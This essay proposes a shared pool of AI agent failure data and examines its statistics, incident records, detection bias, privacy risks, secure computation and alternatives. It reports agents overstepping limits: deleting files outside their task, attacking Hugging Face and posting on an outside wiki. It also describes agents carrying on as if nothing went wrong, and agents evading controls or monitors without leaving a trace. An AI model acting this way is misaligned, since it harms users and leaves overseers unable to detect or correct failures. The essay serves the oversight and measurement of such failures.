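The effect of a safeguard is the easiest figure to calculate. In an example from *Belief at Risk* (2026), human approval cuts unauthorised actions from 100 a year to 20, so the safeguard removes 80% of the risk. The 80% figure is right only if people used the agent equally often in both years. If the number of sessions doubled, the rate per session fell by 90%.

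A clean record provides very little information about the risk of catastrophe. Suppose AI systems complete 10 billion sessions in a year without one. The 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3 per 10 billion sessions, so the data alone can't rule out three catastrophes the following year. Anyone who considers this absurdly high must be relying on reasons other than this data.

Near misses can be used to estimate the early steps in the chain of events leading to a catastrophe. Suppose agents try to get around a control 20 times per million sessions, the control fails in 2% of those cases, and in 5% of the failures nobody notices for a day. An agent would get past the control and go unnoticed for a day about twice in 100 million sessions. But if the chance that such an agent goes on to cause a catastrophe could be anything from one in ten to one in a million, the estimated risk of catastrophe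 is still uncertain by a factor of 100,000.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes how modellers can combine data with judgement by treating an expert's estimate as a prior. Suppose an expert expects 10 unwanted deletions per million sessions but is unsure, so the modeller counts the estimate as only 1 event in 100,000 sessions. If a pool then records 20 events in 8 million sessions, the combined estimate is 21 in 8.1 million, or 2.6 per million, and the expert's guess hardly affects it. But if the expert expects an event once in a trillion sessions, 10 billion sessions without one would hardly change the estimate.

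### A record of an agent that deletes the wrong files

The closest current proposal to an OREDA-style pool for AI is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), from a coalition of more than 120 organisations, including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike. Participating companies would have to disclose certain agent mishaps and keep detailed records, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). SAFE would collect reports of incidents and near misses in confidence, warn affected parties and turn recurring failures into shared safeguards, according to the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open*. Those aims don't include calculating failure rates, which would require a count of sessions as well as failures. SAFE's organisers could still add that count, because the proposal began as a draft for public comment, according to the Linux Foundation's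 *Proposing the SAFE Working Group*.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 publicly disclosed events and shows what a record in a shared pool might contain. It lists separately who acted, how the event became public and whether anyone suffered real harm, and marks missing facts as unknown. Like other public incident databases, it can't give failure rates.

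The example record below draws on these proposals. It describes an imaginary event in which a user asks an agent to empty a temporary folder and the agent also deletes a folder of invoices.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and version | Model X, version 4.1 |
| Agent software and tools | Coding agent 2.3, able to run commands |
| Safeguards | Automatic check of risky commands on; no sandbox |
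| Setting | Customer's computer; agent working unattended |
| Event | Deleted files outside its task |
| Trigger | Ambiguous instruction; no attacker |
| Outcome | Command ran; user restored the files from a backup |
| Severity | 3 out of 10 |
| How detected | User complained two days later |
| Exposure | 4 million sessions and 200 million actions that month with this version, setting and set of safeguards |

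(A sandbox is an isolated area from which an agent can't reach other files.)

The record lists the agent software as well as the model because both affect what goes wrong. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a set of tests for coding agents, found that an agent's design and tools influenced its misbehaviour. In the worst case, agents changed unrelated files in 21.5% of file-management tasks. The rate in ordinary use may be very different from the rate in these tests.

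Members would also have to agree on what "outside its task" means. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 207 incidents and exploits involving files. Deletions made up 39%, and 42% of the reports involved harm outside the project the agent was working on. If one developer counted only deletions outside the project folder and another also counted wrong deletions inside it, their rates would differ even if their agents behaved identically. OREDA's members have the same problem when they define which parts belong to a piece of equipment.

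The severity score could follow the scale in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), where 0 is a fully reversible action in the user's own workspace, 7 is damage comparable to deleting rows from a live database, and 10 is irreversible harm to a whole company. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) graded 547 coding-agent incidents on a five-level scale and put nearly 60% in the top two levels, though that share probably reflects which incidents people bother to report. A pool would need a single scale with worked examples, or its members would score the same incident differently.

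The pool also needs to record blocked deletions. Suppose two agents each attempt 10 wrong deletions per million sessions, and one developer's safeguard blocks nine of them while the other's blocks none. If the pool counts only completed deletions, nobody can tell whether the first developer has a better-behaved agent or a better safeguard.

The exposure entry counts actions as well as sessions because sessions vary so much in length. Suppose two agents each delete a wrong file once in 10 million actions. If one takes 20 actions per session and the other takes 500, their rates are 2 and 50 per million sessions. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) makes the similar point that tests that stop agents after a fixed number of steps don't give the chance of failure per attempt.

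A detailed record is more useful but easier to trace. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) recommends leaving out narrative text and using categories broad enough that each contains sufficient reports. Ten model versions, five settings, six kinds of event and four severity bands make 1,200 combinations. With 300 reports a year, most combinations would be empty, and where one held a single report, a rival might often recognise its source. The trusted third party could keep the detailed records and show members only broader categories.

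### When developers detect different shares of failures

Suppose two developers' agents each delete files outside their task 5 times per million sessions. The first developer detects 80% of these events and the second detects 20%, so they report 4 and 1 per million sessions. After 10 million sessions each, the pool has 40 events from the first and 10 from the second.

OREDA's estimator, which separates real differences from chance, would give an average rate of 2.5 with a standard deviation of about 2.1, when the true average is 5 and the true standard deviation is zero. More data wouldn't help, because the difference between the reports is far too large to be chance. A customer comparing the two developers would choose the one that misses most of its failures, because its reported rate is lower.

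Differences this large are realistic. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use its coding agent, Claude Code, and replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while an automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. A developer relying on people like these would catch less than a sixth as many commands as one relying on the check. Anthropic was promoting the check, and the test didn't measure how many people would notice the damage afterwards. But asking the agent about damage isn't a good substitute for people noticing it, because in the file incidents where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong 68% of the time.

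One remedy is to measure detection and correct for it. The pool's manager could secretly plant 100 realistic wrong deletions in the second developer's logs. If the developer finds 20, the manager can divide its reported rate of 1 by 0.2 to get 5. But finding 20 out of 100 is consistent with a true detection rate of anywhere from 13% to 29%, so the corrected rate could be between about 3.5 and 7.5, even before allowing for chance in the number of real events.

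Planted events may also be easier to find than real ones. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that its check missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, but 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. The two sets involved different kinds of action, so the comparison isn't exact. The 52 cases also include only actions that an employee refused or somebody flagged later. If other cases went unnoticed, the true miss rate is probably higher.

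Sometimes a developer does not detect an incident. OpenAI did not know that its agents had attacked Hugging Face until Hugging Face told it several weeks later (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). A pool therefore needs reports from victims and other outsiders, which its manager can compare with developers' own records. SafeOCS found missing drilling failures in a similar way, by checking the regulator's weekly well reports.

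### What a member can learn by subtraction

Suppose three developers form a pool that publishes a total of 20 events in 8 million sessions. One member had 10 events in 2 million sessions, so it can work out by subtraction that the other two had 10 in 6 million. Its own rate is 5 events per million sessions, and the combined rate for the other two is about 1.7.

If the pool also publishes how much the developers differ, the member may be able to work out each rival's exact number of events. With the same figures, OREDA's estimator gives a standard deviation of 1.6. If the member knows from its rivals' user numbers that one had 2 million sessions and the other had 4 million, it can work out that the smaller rival had 2 of their 10 events and the larger had 8, because no other split gives that standard deviation.

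OREDA's members accept some guessing of this kind, but they mostly share failures of equipment that other companies made, while AI developers would be revealing faults in their own products.

A pool with more members is safer, because a company that subtracts its own records from the total is left with the combined figure for a larger group. Two members can still share their figures and subtract both, and comparing the totals published before and after a company leaves can reveal that company's figures. ORX partly avoids the second problem by keeping former members' losses in its database. An AI pool could also publish yearly instead of monthly and give only a rounded range. But if three members had 20 events in total, rounding coarse enough to hide one developer's 10 events would leave little information in the published figure.

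### What secure computation can hide

Cryptography can let companies calculate a total without showing anyone their own figures. In one simple method, each of the three developers splits its number of events into three random-looking numbers that add up to the original. The developer keeps one and sends one to each of the other two developers.

| | Number held by A | Number held by B | Number held by C | Total |
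|---|---|---|---|---|
| A had 2 events | 40 | −65 | 27 | 2 |
| B had 10 events | −12 | 90 | −68 | 10 |
| C had 8 events | 33 | −9 | −16 | 8 |
| Sum that each announces | 61 | 16 | −57 | 20 |

A receives −12 from B but cannot tell from that number that B had 10 events. Each developer announces only the sum of the numbers it holds, and the three sums add up to 20.

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tried a related method on losses from cyberattacks. Their system, SCRAM (Secure Cyber Risk Aggregation and Measurement), uses a form of encryption that allows data to be added without decrypting it. Seven large companies, with an average of 50,000 employees, contributed data on 50 security incidents, according to Finadium. The researchers could analyse which missing precautions might have prevented the losses without seeing any company's data.

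SCRAM's purpose was close to that of an AI failure pool. The Belfer Center noted, in a summary of a talk by Daniel Weitzner, one of SCRAM's developers, that companies already shared information about threats and vulnerabilities, but this gave little guidance for overall strategy. Leading AI developers are in much the same position now.

With SCRAM, companies don't have to trust one organisation with everybody's records. SCRAM's developers warned that thieves could break into a trusted third party's database, according to Help Net Security's *Which cybersecurity failures cost companies the most*. An AI pool would be an attractive target, because detailed records of how agents got past safeguards could help attackers do the same.

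In the trial, companies typed their data into computers with no network connection, and the software could only count and add, according to *Orchestrating Collaborative Cybersecurity* (2022). A system like SCRAM could still, in principle, calculate OREDA's average and spread of failure rates, because both need only addition if each developer first does some arithmetic on its own figures.

Encrypted data can still be wrong. One company in the SCRAM trial supplied badly formatted data, which harmed the analysis. Software can check a record's format before encrypting it, but it can't detect that a developer left out its worst event or noticed only a fifth of its events. OREDA's project manager can read a strange record and ask about it, which nobody can do with encrypted data.

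Secure computation hides the inputs to a calculation, except for what people can infer from the result, so it also doesn't prevent subtraction. The developer with 10 events could still work out that its rivals had 2 and 8. *Advancing SCRAM* (Magrefty, 2024) extended the approach to small datasets, which an AI pool with a few members would produce for its rarest failures.

A sensible compromise might be to encrypt the session counts, which are commercially sensitive and easy to add up, and have a third party read the incident records. But the third party then couldn't check the session counts, so an outside auditor would have to visit each developer to do that.

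### New models and shared faults

Developers replace models so quickly that a failure rate can go out of date within months. This matters less for common failures, because a popular agent can complete millions of sessions soon after its release. For rare failures, analysts would have to borrow data from older models. They could use OREDA's estimator to decide how much weight to give the old data, treating successive versions as separate groups and measuring how much the failure rate usually changes between them. A sudden improvement or a new kind of failure could still make the old data misleading.

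Different developers' agents can also share a fault. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) reconstructed ten destructive incidents and ran OpenAI's and Anthropic's coding agents through them. In an incident involving placeholder files, both agents repeated the original deletion every time. In the other nine, neither agent caused harm in 27 sessions, but that is too few sessions to rule out a harm rate of 10%.

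Shared faults matter most when one AI system monitors another. Suppose an agent makes a certain mistake once in 100 sessions, and another developer's monitor overlooks one mistake in 100. If these failures are independent, one mistake should go unnoticed in every 10,000 sessions on average. If the same misleading file causes both failures, the true figure could be close to one in 100. To detect this, the pool would need records of which failures occurred on several developers' systems, not just a total for each developer.

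Finding shared faults doesn't require pooling failure rates, however. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) describes FLARE-AI, a system that can send one report to every affected developer. At its launch, only a few organisations had agreed to receive the reports.

### The case for a pool

Even an imperfect pool could improve on current estimates, many of which come from a few experts and AI systems imitating experts. Public incident records are a poor alternative. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that four people, not counting anonymous contributors, had submitted half of the incidents in the AI Incident Database. In Kumar and colleagues' registry, 24% of the events in which a generative AI agent acted involved real harm, but the share rises to 40% without the ten largest sources.

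Developers already collect some of the data such a pool would need. Anthropic keeps an internal log of its agents' misbehaviour, including a case where an agent deleted shared branches of a code project after misreading an instruction. OpenAI monitored tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents over five months. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that about 1,000 runs triggered alerts of moderate severity and none triggered alerts of the highest severity. That is at most about 50 moderate alerts per million runs. An alert isn't a confirmed failure, but OpenAI evidently counts both events and runs.

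Sharing would help most with failures that each developer sees once a year or less. Suppose five developers each have a billion sessions a year:

| True failure rate | Expected at one developer | Expected in the pool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per million sessions | 1,000 a year | 5,000 a year |
| 1 per billion sessions | 1 a year | 5 a year |
| 1 per trillion sessions | 1 in 1,000 years | 1 in 200 years |

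Pooling would help most with failures that are neither common nor extremely rare. A developer with 1,000 failures already knows its own rate to within about 6%, and for the rarest failures, even pooled data would provide almost no information within a model's lifetime. For failures between these extremes, more than a third of the developers would see none in a given year, while the pool would contain about five. That is enough for a rough estimate of the rate and, more usefully, every member could learn from the five investigations.

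Pooling data on common failures still shows how much developers differ. A new company with no history, or a regulator setting one limit for all developers, needs that range as well as the average. The pool can show the range only if it keeps each developer's figures separate and measures what share of its failures each one detects.

### The case against a pool

The most serious objection is that a pool would measure minor failures well and the most dangerous ones badly. Customers complain when an agent deletes their invoices, but an agent that evades its controls may leave no record. OpenAI was unaware of the Hugging Face attack, which suggests that severe failures aren't always easy to detect. Governments or developers might then cite a low, precise rate of minor failures as evidence that a model is safe.

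A pool could reduce this danger by publishing a separate rate for each kind of failure and not combining them into a single safety score. Risk modellers would also have to keep estimating the chance of catastrophe by judgement and show how wide the range is. Neither step makes hidden failures easier to find. Finding them depends on planted tests and reports from outsiders, and nobody has shown that planted tests resemble how a very capable agent would behave when trying to avoid detection.

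A pool might even discourage developers from looking for failures. The developer that detects 80% of its failures appears four times as dangerous as its rival, so it would gain by weakening its monitors. Keeping the companies' names secret helps, as long as other members can't work them out. Correcting for detection rates works better because it removes most of the reward for missing failures. But the correction works only if an outsider chooses the tests and the developer can't recognise them.

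Large developers may also see little benefit in sharing. They have enough sessions to estimate the rates of common failures on their own, and each would be giving smaller rivals information about its weak points. A reciprocity rule would fix this only if the large developers valued the shared data more than what they gave up. They would probably find detailed accounts of rare failures more useful than rates, but they would also be least willing to share those accounts.

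Letting the users of AI run the pool, as the users of equipment run OREDA, would avoid several of these problems. The members would be banks, software firms and hospitals that use agents. They would report faults in somebody else's product, they see the damage themselves, and there are far more than six of them, which makes subtraction harder. But they may not know when a developer has changed the model or its safeguards, so the pool would still need version histories from developers. This design is an inference from OREDA, not a published proposal, though SAFE's broad coalition might be able to try it.

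### Alternatives to a pool

A government could hold the data instead. ARI, an American advocacy group, proposes in *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025) that such a database be modelled on federal systems like the confidential one for aviation. Reporting forms would accept as much information as possible but require very little, and contributors could reveal their identity only to the database's staff. The Federation of American Scientists has also proposed a voluntary federal hub.

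Short forms would encourage companies to report, but a company could leave out the number of sessions, which is needed to calculate a failure rate. Voluntary reporting would also miss the companies with the most to hide. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues argue for collecting structured reports from developers after release, as health and transport regulators do. GovAI wants reports to be compulsory. It would also specify which data developers must preserve and make it easier to tell whose agent caused an incident, so that a victim could alert the right developer to a failure that had gone undetected.

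Companies are more likely to report candidly if the government can't easily use the report against them. A pilot writing for CircleID recalls that filing an aviation safety report promptly gave limited immunity for an accidental violation. European aviation law requires reports and protects the people who make them, so compulsory reporting doesn't have to lead to punishment. A government-held AI pool could therefore reach more companies than a contract could, but only if a law protected the reports and required session counts. Even then, companies might leave out some failures, as they do with SafeOCS.

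Insurers could supply data on the size of losses, which developers lack. They know how much they paid and how many customers they insured. But an insurer sees only losses above the customer's deductible, so the small ones would be missing. A year of insurance is also a poor measure of exposure, since one customer may run a hundred agent sessions and another a hundred million. Insurance data would be most useful for estimating how much an incident costs, and developers' data for estimating how often incidents happen. As with bank losses, both datasets would have to use the same minimum loss before anyone could multiply the frequency of incidents by their cost.

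The simplest alternative is for each developer to publish its own rates. Competitors would only have to agree on some common definitions, and there would be no pooled total from which they could subtract their own figures. Anyone could apply OREDA's estimator to the published rates. OpenAI's monitoring results are a small step in this direction. In September 2026, the company also introduced a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour and disclosed six more incidents.

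But a company that publishes voluntarily chooses what to leave out. OpenAI did not publicly disclose that its agents had written to outside websites until researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on an old German wiki, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Published rates would be credible only if an outside auditor could check the logs, the session counts and the share of planted failures that the developer caught. Publishing would also make candid developers look worse than less candid rivals, which is the main reason developers might prefer a confidential pool.
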